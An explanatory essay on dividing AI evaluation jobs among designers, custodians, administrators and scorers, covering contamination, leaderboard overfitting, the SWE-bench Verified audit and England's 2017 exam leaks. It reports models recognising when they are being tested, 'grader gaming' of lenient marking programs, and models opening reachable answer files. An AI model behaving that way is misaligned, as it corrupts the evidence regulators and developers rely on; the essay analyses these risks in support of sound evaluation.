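# Separating the design, custody and administration of AI evaluations

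## The separate jobs in an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tasks may be exam questions in chemistry, faults to repair in a computer program, or requests that the model ought to refuse. Companies advertise the scores, and companies and governments consult them when judging whether a model is safe to release. Producing a score involves several jobs: writing the questions, keeping them secret, running the model and marking its answers. One team can do all of these jobs, even a team at the company that trained the model, or they can be divided among people who have little to do with one another.

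It matters who does each job because readers cannot tell from a score alone how the model achieved it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. Such cases are harder to tell apart with AI models because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

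### From the first decision to the last

The designer of an evaluation decides what it measures and writes its items and scoring rules. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely what they will measure before they build or run anything. The network's members are public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. An item is a single question or task with its answer or marking rule. Larger testing programmes keep an item bank, which holds more items than any one test uses. They draw each test from the bank according to a test outline, which sets the number of items per topic and is fixed before anyone writes or chooses any items.

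The custodian holds the questions and answers and decides who may see them. A held-out set consists of items that the custodian keeps from the people who train the model, so that the items can't be used in training or in choosing between models.

The administrator runs the model on the test and sets the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts. This takes skill, because a model may fail an item only because it lacked a calculator or a clear instruction. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and much of that work can go into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scorer, a person or a program, marks the answers. Somebody then acts on the result. The developer is the organisation that trained the model.

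In school testing, the Joint Committee on Testing Practices' *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* (2004) gives separate duties to "test developers", who construct tests, and "test users", who select tests, administer them or make decisions based on the scores. It accepts that the roles may overlap and that either group may do the scoring.

| Job | Holder | What the holder must know | Possible gain from a high score | Possible gain from a low score |
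|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Designer | Which ability matters, and for what decision | Favour with developers, who like to quote the test | A name for setting a hard test |
| Writing items | Designer | The subject, the right answers, the marking rules | The same | The same, and a test that stays useful for longer |
| Choosing items | Designer, or a custodian drawing from a bank | The test outline and the contents of the bank | The same | The same |
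| Holding items | Custodian | Who has seen each item, and when | Little; a sudden jump casts doubt on the secrecy | Apparent proof that nothing leaked |
| Running the model | Administrator | The items and how to get good work from the model, but not the answers | Credit for skilled elicitation | Less work, and a welcome result if the test concerns dangerous abilities |
| Scoring | Scorer | The answers and marking rules, but not which model wrote what | Goodwill from a client | A name for strictness |
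| Acting on the result | Regulator, customer or company manager | What the score measures and how uncertain it is | Grounds to buy or deploy | Grounds to refuse, or to bargain |
| Training the model | Developer | Broad areas of weakness, but not the items | Sales, investment, standing | Permission to release, if the test concerns dangerous abilities |

The score a developer wants depends on the test. It wants a high score on a programming test, but a low score on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because a low score there removes an obstacle to release. Careless elicitation lowers that score whether or not the model is safe.

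### Three pairs

An evaluation can separate some of these roles and merge others. If the designer and developer are separate, the people who train the model do not write its test. If the administrator and developer are separate, the people who train the model do not run the test. Separating the designer from the administrator goes further, because the people who wrote the items must give them to someone else to run, even when both groups are outside the developer. The strict form of the claim that different people should do these jobs includes this last separation.

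The strict form does not include the other two. When a company runs a public benchmark on its own new model, the designer and administrator are different people because outsiders designed the test. The company still picks the prompts, the number of attempts and the run that it reports.

Government testing has often had the reverse arrangement, in which the testers are separate from the AI developers but the same institutes do much of both the design and the running. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each member institute did in three joint exercises that the international network held in 2024 and 2025 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. In every exercise, the lead institutes, which were government bodies and not AI companies, also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the exercise on languages, Singapore wrote the annotation guide and the metrics calculator,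 then ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform.

Other members either designed tests or ran them, but not both. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but the lead ran them, according to the published reports. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues also divide design into setting the framework (what counts as harm, which scorers to use) and contributing content within a framework that others set, as Kenya did. They regard such a split as a loss of independence for whoever cannot run their own test, which is a serious objection to treating separation as good in itself. Automated scoring in the July 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools. We cannot tell from the records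 whether the division of work caused the errors.

Evidence for separating one pair of jobs does not carry over to another pair. If companies produce overly favorable results when they test their own models, that is a reason to separate the administrator from the developer, but not to stop an outside institute from running a test it wrote.

### Four ways of keeping jobs apart

The simplest barrier is to give different jobs to different people within one organisation. Google's guidance for developers distinguishes evaluations done throughout training from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team usually carries out at key milestones, though both groups work for the company that sells the model.

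A second barrier separates organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme of this kind in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, NIST hosts and scores the test as a neutral third party, and model providers submit their models. According to NIST's *FAQs*, data providers get measurements of top models without running the evaluation themselves, and model providers see how they compare with others on data that nobody trained on. All three pairs remain separate as long as no data provider also submits a model. The programme is small so far, having opened with three tests and results from a single model.

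Doing jobs at different times can also separate them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes that designers finish a test before the model's release and that the items stay secret until the evaluation. Contributors who write items after a model appears can pick ones that favour or handicap it. Finishing the test beforehand prevents designers from tailoring items to that model's observed mistakes, no matter who pays the designers.

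The remaining method limits what each person knows. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, includes a question on whether graders were blind to the identity of what they marked. The same limit can apply to one person at different stages of the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings using 70 to 80% of the items and do not look at the rest until the final run. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" version built on secure computing hardware, in which the outside evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Previously, either the evaluator had to share its prompts or Google had to share the weights.

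Moving a job to a different organisation mainly changes the motives of the people doing it, whereas limiting what people know changes what they are able to do. An independent institute has better motives than the developer, but its questions are not secret if it leaves them in a folder the developer can open.

### Contamination, teaching to the test and evaluation awareness

Contamination means that test items or their answers reach a model before or during the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model from the Chinese company Baidu that was given one problem from the public programming test HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions, although none of the four was in its input. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. Contamination can also happen during a test, when a model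 with internet access looks up the answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls that "solution contamination".

Teaching to the test means preparing for a test's known content instead of for the wider ability it is meant to measure. James Popham, an education professor, explained the harm in ASCD's *Teaching to the Test?* (2001) with a vocabulary test of 25 words that stand for a list of 500. A pupil who knows 60% of the list should get about 60% of the test right. If the teacher drills the class on the 25 words, the score no longer indicates how many of the other 475 they know. Popham objected equally to teaching with "clone items", which change only a question's surface details, such as Gloria's 14 pears to Joe's 14 bananas, and keep the same sum. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the score of one Chinese AI model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 83.8%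 to 68.0% when researchers slightly altered 89 familiar programming tasks. Over-preparation for the original tasks would produce such a fall, though some of it could come from the altered tasks being harder.

Writers differ on where to draw the line between these two problems. Angulo and colleagues count heavy exposure to a test's patterns as a type of contamination. Separate terms are more useful here because secrecy can keep an item out of training but cannot stop a developer from practising on similar items.

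Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is taking a test, whether or not it says so or acts differently. For example, a model given a request about an invented company, with a password left in plain view, might note in its reasoning that the scene looks staged. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most advanced models can often recognise an evaluation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model so often said it suspected a test. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues examined, internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. Recognising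 a test need not change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect differed in size and direction from model to model.

### Two hundred questions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can spot dangerous combinations of medicines. One team writes 200 questions from published case reports, stores them on company servers, runs the model and marks the answers. The model gets 152 right, or 76%.

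A colleague gathering training text may have copied part of the folder. If a share *c* of the items leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on fresh questions is *a*, then the expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. If 40 of the 200 items leaked and the true accuracy is 70%, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, which is six points too high. Even without a leak, the published case reports may be in the training data, so the model could answer from memorized text when the test is supposed to measure reasoning.

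The people training the model can also ask the team next door what the questions look like and produce thousands of similar ones for practice. Or they can use the test to choose between versions of the model. If ten versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, each score on a 200-question test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would on average be about five points too high. The real excess would be smaller, because all ten versions are tested on the same questions.

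The team's own work can also make the score misleading. Its writers may have seen earlier versions fail on children's doses and written few questions about them. The team may have tried several prompts and reported the best result. Its markers may have been lenient with half-right answers, or its marking program may have accepted any answer that contained the right drug name. A model can exploit that weakness without solving the problem, which CAISI calls "grader gaming". The answer file may be stored where a model with file access can open it. The model may recognise 200 neatly formatted questions as an exam and take more care than it would with a hurried pharmacist. The company might also never have mentioned a poor score.

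An outside institute could take over these jobs one at a time. If it only writes the questions, the developer can no longer leave out topics its model fails on. The developer can still influence the result in other ways, since the questions still go to its servers.

Custody on its own achieves less than it seems to. If the institute keeps the questions but the developer runs the test, the institute must hand them over on the day of the test. The first run may be uncontaminated, but every later version of the model will be tested on questions the company has already seen.

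When the institute also runs the test, the developer can no longer choose the prompts, and a cap on the number of versions it may submit stops it from picking the luckiest. The developer may still record the test items if the institute sends them to the model through the developer's online service. The score may also be too low, because the institute knows the model less well than the developer does and may elicit less from it. Whether the model can reach the answer file depends on how well the test is isolated, no matter who runs it.

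Independent scorers who do not know whose model they are marking have no reason to be lenient, but using them does not fix a faulty marking program. If the institute may also publish without the developer's consent, the developer can no longer hide a poor score.

At this point one institute holds every job except training, and only the strict separation remains. The institute's writers could still drop a question after seeing the model's answer, loosen a marking rule, or adjust the prompts until the test gives the result they expected. Handing the run to a second organisation makes each of these harder. But the person reading the transcripts will then not have written the questions, and may record a failure where the writer would have seen at once that the question was ambiguous. The institute could prevent much of the same tampering more cheaply by freezing the questions, prompts and marking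 rules before the run, which separates design from administration in time.

Some ways of compromising a test remain no matter which jobs are handed to outside organisations. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private held-out set prevents only one of their five types of contamination, the direct leak of the items. The case reports are still public, and the developer can still guess the format from any description of the test and practise on similar questions. A model that could tell the test questions from a pharmacist's ordinary messages when one team did everything can still do so when two outside organisations share the work, because the questions are the same.

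## How knowledge of a test reaches the model

A developer's model can benefit from knowledge of a test in four ways. The training data may contain the items themselves, or it may contain paraphrases or discussions that reveal them. The developer's staff may choose training data that resembles the test, or they may use test scores to choose between versions of the model. The first two require someone to have had the text of the items. Choosing similar training data requires only a description of the test, and choosing between versions requires only the scores.

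A test usually gets copied after its designer posts it online. A program that gathers web pages for training saves it, and the text enters the training data unless the developer filters it out. Training adjusts the model to predict each next word, so it gets better at producing the answer that follows each question. Items can also leak when an administrator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked from that moment. The authors work at Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, so they have an interest in the fresh contests they recommend.

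Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and discussion. People reword questions for their own problem sets, explain the answers on forums, or write about the source material before anyone makes a test from it. In one Kaggle competition on earthquake prediction, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph.

A developer makes lookalike data by collecting or generating problems of the same type as the test's. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls training on these problems "benchmaxxing". When a developer instead tests several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best, the published score includes some luck, even if no version was trained on a test item.

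### What a leaked item is worth

The last section's formula for leaked items assumed that the model gets all of them right. If a share *c* of the test has leaked and the model gets only a share *m* of the leaked items right, its expected score exceeds its true accuracy *a* by *c*(*m* − *a*). For example, if 10% of the items have leaked, the model gets 95% of those right and its true accuracy is 40%, the excess is 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

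Strong models gain less from the same leak, which adds only 1.5 points to a model with a true accuracy of 80%. If both models have seen the same items, the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36, but the better model still comes first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports this pattern for widely used public models on standard tests. Its method measures each model against a clean reference and cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally, so the finding applies only to rankings. That may be enough for a customer choosing between two models, but not for a regulator checking whether a model has reached a fixed threshold, since a leak can push every model over it.

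*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every leaked item wrong and recomputes the score to estimate how much the leaks inflated it. Averaged over 20 tests, scores fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points for two of four base models, 5.0 for a third, and 16.6 for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The calculation subtracts *cm* where the formula above gives *c*(*m* − *a*), so it overstates the effect of the leaks it finds, because the model would have answered some of those items correctly anyway. It also misses any leaked item that the model did not write out.

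### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. AI developers then reported scores on it with nearly every major model release.

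In February 2026 OpenAI stopped doing so. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case they called a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair with any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI had picked tasks on which a model did badly, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. But 82 tasks are 16% of the whole test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

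To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifying number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, and without that number nobody can work out how inflated the scores were.

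Leaks raise scores more on the faulty tasks. If a task requires a name that its description leaves out, a model with no prior knowledge of the test almost always fails, so *a* is close to zero and a leak adds nearly the whole mark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If prior knowledge explains all 31, it added about six points to the score. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a certain version of Django had introduced it. That information was in Django's public release notes, so the model could have learned it without seeing the test, and removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed it.

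OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model that could recite a complete repair. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, yet the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, a model that had not seen the solutions could score no higher than about 70%. But some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Leaked solutions could also lift a score above 70%, and the audit does not show how much each of these contributed.

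### Comparing a test with its twin

Outsiders can check for contamination by writing a second version of a test and comparing a model's scores on the two. A model that has memorized the public version should do worse on the new one if both are equally hard. That condition is difficult to meet because rewording a question often changes its difficulty.

*CleanScore* (2026) compares models' performance on public test items and on versions written for the audit, under a preregistered plan. It uses a private bank of control items because no model is known to be clean. It also describes a check on such methods that used 74 copies of Llama-2-7B, which researchers had contaminated by known amounts. The measured advantage on the public wording rose with the amount of contamination. It reached +0.187 for copies trained on the test itself and was −0.012 for copies trained only on the legitimate training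 questions, so the comparison can detect memorised wording. Where *CleanScore* finds no such advantage, it does not conclude that the models are clean, because a model can handle new wording and still have trained on many similarly structured problems.

Another design splits one test into a published half and a private half. *GIM* (2026) did this for 47 model configurations and found that ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, with no model standing out as better on the public half. This suggests that leaked items did not distort the scores much, though the evidence is weak if the public half had only just been published when the models were tested. The comparison also can't detect the effect of training data that resembles the test, which would help equally on both halves.

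The evidence from older tests is less favourable. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one answer option in multiple-choice questions and asked three leading models to supply it. The models did so far less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. As the last section mentioned, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost almost 16 points when researchers altered familiar programming tasks. These results are consistent with one another if leakage depends on how long a test has been public and on who trained the model, in which case a clean result for one test is poor evidence about another.

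### The best of many tries

Picking the version with the highest score overstates accuracy, and the excess grows with the number of versions tried. It was about five points for the ten versions in the last section. On 300 items with a true accuracy of 50%, one score has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If 20 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 5.4 points, above the true accuracy. With 100 versions, the excess is 7.2 points. Quadrupling the number of items halves the excess.

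Versions of one model tend to fail the same items. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts 5.4 points to 2.7. If some versions really are better, the developer's choice is also partly justified.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full test. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. Two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, a score the researchers estimated to be 0.9 points too high. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the excess would have been nearly five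 points. But 0.9 points is still larger than 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest came from a test with only 50 tasks. Keeping a test private does not reduce the excess, because the luck comes from the small number of tasks.

Those estimates cover selection among published entries, but not the versions that a developer tried and never published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined such versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could test such variants and then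 release only the best.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a developer could gain from chance variation by publishing only the higher score. Two different candidates for the same release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated larger numbers of tries, but they report the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the paper's summary and about 50 from 20 variants in its main text. Publishing only the best of several scores must raise the expected score, but the size of the gain on the real site is uncertain. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed there.

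Private testing also supplied training data. A developer that serves its own model receives every request that visitors send to it, so testing more variants brings in more requests. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues then trained models on a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little, so this was teaching to the test, and it required no access to ArenaHard's own items.

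The jobs were already separate at the Arena, where no developer wrote the requests, ran the comparisons or cast the votes. The problem was the rules, which let some developers try many times and withdraw the results. Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

### Limiting what a score reveals

A host can also restrict what each submission reveals. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm for this purpose. It keeps a published best error rate for each entrant and a margin, *η*, and handles submissions as follows:

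1. Compute the submission's error rate on the held-out items.
2. If that rate is lower than the published best by more than *η*, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The published error rate lies between 0 and 1 and must fall by about *η* each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/*η* times, however many submissions arrive. The entrant learns almost nothing from the other submissions. For *k* submissions and *n* items, Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin *η*, the published figure very probably differs from the lowest true error rate so far by at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

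An ordinary leaderboard gives no such protection. On a test with yes-or-no answers, an entrant can submit many random answer sheets, keep those that score better than half, and answer each item by majority vote among them. With *k* submissions and *n* scored items, the combined sheet beats chance by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), although the entrant knows nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on 4,000 scored items. The ordinary leaderboard's score quickly drifted from the true score, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

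One version of the Ladder calculates its margin from the data instead of fixing it in advance. It compares the new submission item by item with the previous best, takes the standard deviation of the differences and divides it by √*n*. If the two models disagree on a fifth of 300 items, the margin is about 2.6 points, so the leaderboard would not show a rise from 50% to 51%.

Luck can still raise a score under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also prove that, with *k* submissions and *n* test items, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if the entrant fixed all the submissions in advance. That is about the size of the ordinary best-of-many effect. The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 20 submissions and 300 items, its error bound of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) is 0.31, or 31 points, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. *Toward a Better Understanding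 of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder stands up well to many submissions but may be vulnerable to entrants who use many accounts, each with its own ladder.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a "reusable holdout" that answers a wider range of questions. The analyst has a training set, and the host has a holdout set from the same source. The analyst may ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy, and the host's algorithm, Thresholdout, answers like this:

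1. Compute the average on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training figure, which the analyst could have computed alone.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout figure with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst therefore learns about the holdout set mainly when a result from the training set does not replicate on it. For *q* questions, a budget *B*, a permitted error *τ* and a chance of failure *β*, the required number of holdout items is of the order of (ln(*q*/*β*)/*τ*²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*q*/*β*)/*τ*))}. The number of questions enters only through its logarithm, so the host can answer a huge number of them as long as few count against the budget.

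Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data. They used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set both to choose 500 attributes and to measure accuracy got a result above 63%. With Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. However, the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and small tests could not meet the proof's conditions. For an error of 5 points, 20 queries to the holdout set and a 5% chance of failure, the first factor in the proof's formula for holdout size is alone about 2,400 items.

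Thresholdout is also hard to apply to today's language models because it compares a training set with a holdout set from the same source, and a language model's training text and test items have no common source. A custodian could perhaps publish half of the test and use that half in place of the training set. Neither algorithm helps once the developer has the items, since both control only the numbers that the host returns.

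### Why older tests survived reuse

Such precautions came to look almost unnecessary in the following years. Sculley and colleagues recall being surprised by two findings from 2019. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on newly collected pictures and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years. Roelofs and colleagues found that Kaggle's public leaderboards were good predictors of how entries ranked on private data, even with thousands of teams competing.

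Blum and Hardt had already offered the explanation that researchers are in effect running the Ladder by hand if they take notice only when a new model clearly beats the previous best. In their trial with 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

There are good reasons to doubt that these older findings carry over to language models. They concern models that researchers trained from scratch on a fixed training set, where knowledge of the test could get in mainly through scores. A language model's training data may contain the test itself. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried contained detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. The older contests also gave little reward for adding training data that resembled the test,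 because their training questions already came from the same source as the test. Both findings also concern how the models ranked, and a ranking can be correct even when every score is too high.

### Keeping the developer unsure of the tasks

Holding back items and limiting scores does not prevent training on data that resembles the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this problem in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Many tasks matter to society, each weighted by its importance. The evaluator knows of some and the developer knows of others. The developer often knows of more because it has private tests, but it does not know which tasks the evaluator has. Some tasks are unknown to both.

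The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then trains its model to get the best score it can. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from working on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator does not know every task, no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society, because it may omit an important task. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer does best to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. For example, if the developer knows of ten tasks and the evaluator has only four of them, the developer would train for just those four if they were published, but for all ten if they were kept private and it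 considered each equally likely.

So the method works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The shortfall from the best possible outcome is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance. Here *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. A developer that correctly guesses the four tasks will train for those four. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often cannot measure what a developer believes.

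The uncertainty also shrinks as testing continues. One task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use several, but the developer learns from each one it sees. Under the paper's assumptions, if the evaluator reveals *s* tasks in each of *t* rounds and *N* tasks exist, the bound on the shortfall is 4*B* × *st*/(*st* + *N*). With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing one per round delays that to round 400. The evaluator can restore uncertainty only by finding gaps in its collection and filling them, for example after users report failures that no test predicted.

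In a simulation based on the results of 48 models on the question set MMLU-Pro, a well-informed developer came close to the best outcome when the test was drawn at random, but fell well short when it was a published list, however long. The simulation represented the developer with an equation, and no study has yet shown a real company broadening its training because it was unsure of a test. The argument that uncertainty encourages broader training is still persuasive, but it holds only while the developer cannot predict the subjects and format of the questions.

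### Which routes separate jobs can close

| Route to the model | What the developer needs | Separation that helps | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied items | The text of the items | Custodian from developer | Items sent to the developer's servers during a run |
| Paraphrases and discussion | Text that gives the items away | Designer and custodian from developer, with newly written items | Public sources that the designer drew on |
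| Lookalike training data | A description of the test | None directly; an unpredictable choice of tasks weakens it | Practice on any predictable subject or format |
| Choosing versions by score | Scores | Administrator from developer, with few tries and every result published | Luck among the models of different developers |

All four routes end at the developer, and none depends on whether the designer also runs the test. Separating the designer from the administrator therefore closes none of them, and it means more people see the items. The case for separating them has to rest on the tampering by designers that the last section described.

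## Writing questions without knowing which will be used

The people best able to write a test often also prepare candidates for it, so separating the two roles can exclude the best writers. In England, practising teachers help write the national school examinations and then teach pupils who sit them. After two leaks in 2017, the examinations regulator, Ofqual, considered banning teachers from doing both. It decided to let them continue, but to stop them from knowing which of their questions would appear.

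### The Pre-U leaks

Both leaks concerned Cambridge Pre-U, an alternative to A levels, the exams pupils in England usually take before university. Eton's head of economics had helped set the Pre-U economics paper, which Eton's pupils were taking for the first time. The headmaster, Simon Henderson, told MPs that members of the economics department had reported their head, according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). Henderson passed the report to the exam board, and the school dismissed the teacher. At Winchester, the head of art history, also a Pre-U examiner, gave pupils "prior information on exam questions", according to the London Review of Books' *How to be topp*. The school suspended him and annulled the results of two exams, according to the Department for Education's *Education in the media* (2017).

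Accounts of the Eton case differ. Ofqual's *Teacher involvement in developing exam papers and other confidential assessments* (2017) describes both teachers as disclosing information to their students. The headmaster's letter, quoted in the London Review of Books, describes the economics teacher as sharing "practice questions" with colleagues. If the letter is right, keeping the writer away from his own pupils would not have been enough, because his colleagues could have passed the questions on without knowing what they were.

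The double role was common. Henderson told the Education Committee that eight Eton teachers helped to set ten exams between them, and that Eton's pupils sat seven of the ten.

### What Ofqual found

Ofqual estimated that about 1,300 teachers help to write exams in a typical year. In 2017 the exam boards produced about 2,200 papers. Three cases of a writer disclosing confidential material were proven in 2015, one in 2016 and three in 2017. If 1,300 teachers wrote exams in each of those years, that is about one proven case a year for every 560 teachers.

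The true number is probably higher, because a teacher who leaks questions may never be counted if the pupils keep quiet. Michelle Meadows, then an Ofqual director, told the Education Committee that malpractice comes to light mostly through whistleblowers, and that only some exam boards monitored the results of the question writers' own pupils.

Ofqual named three risks. A teacher may deliberately tell pupils or colleagues what is in a forthcoming exam, a teacher who knows the questions may narrow the teaching towards them, consciously or not, and the public may lose confidence in the qualifications. Unconscious narrowing is the hardest to detect, because a colleague sees only a lesson on a syllabus topic.

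Interviews with 12 teachers who wrote exams, in Ofqual's *Review of the safeguards used to prevent disclosure of confidential information* (2018), suggest how narrowing might happen. Eight taught, or had taught, the course they wrote for. Most of these eight said they forgot their questions because they wrote them so far ahead. But one said the board reminded him by sending him the mark scheme to check shortly before the exam. Several others said nobody can "unknow" a question, and some thought a writer remembers the topic even after forgetting the wording. The teachers who wrote for their own course also said they avoided "question spotting", the usual revision exercise of guessing what will come up. So knowing the questions changed how even scrupulous teachers taught, possibly to their pupils' disadvantage.

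### Why Ofqual did not ban the double role

Ofqual concluded that a ban would be difficult to introduce and enforce. A writer could not move to a school that taught the course, and a school that employed a writer could not switch to that writer's exam board. Recruitment would be hardest when the government reformed the exams, because that is when many schools switch boards and the boards need new papers. Barnaby Lenon, chairman of the Independent Schools Council, told the Education Committee that only one board offered a third of qualifications, so in those subjects a writer would have no rival course to teach.

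Ofqual also argued that no other group had both the subject knowledge and a sense of how pupils of every ability would respond. This is a good reason to have teachers write the questions, but a weaker reason to let them teach the same course. Four interviewees had never taught the course they wrote for, and all four thought that teaching the subject at the same level was enough. Ofqual's decision therefore rests mostly on staffing. The interview report accepted that full separation would be safest, but concluded that the boards could not replace so many writers in the short or medium term without considerable risk.

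Under rules that took effect in August 2018, Ofqual's *Conditions and guidance* requires exam boards to keep an up-to-date record of all conflicts of interest and to take all reasonable steps to stop teachers who have seen confidential material from disclosing it. According to the guidance, the record should cover teaching jobs, private tutoring and close relatives who teach or will sit the exam. The board should keep each entry at least until the material is no longer confidential, even if the writer stops teaching.

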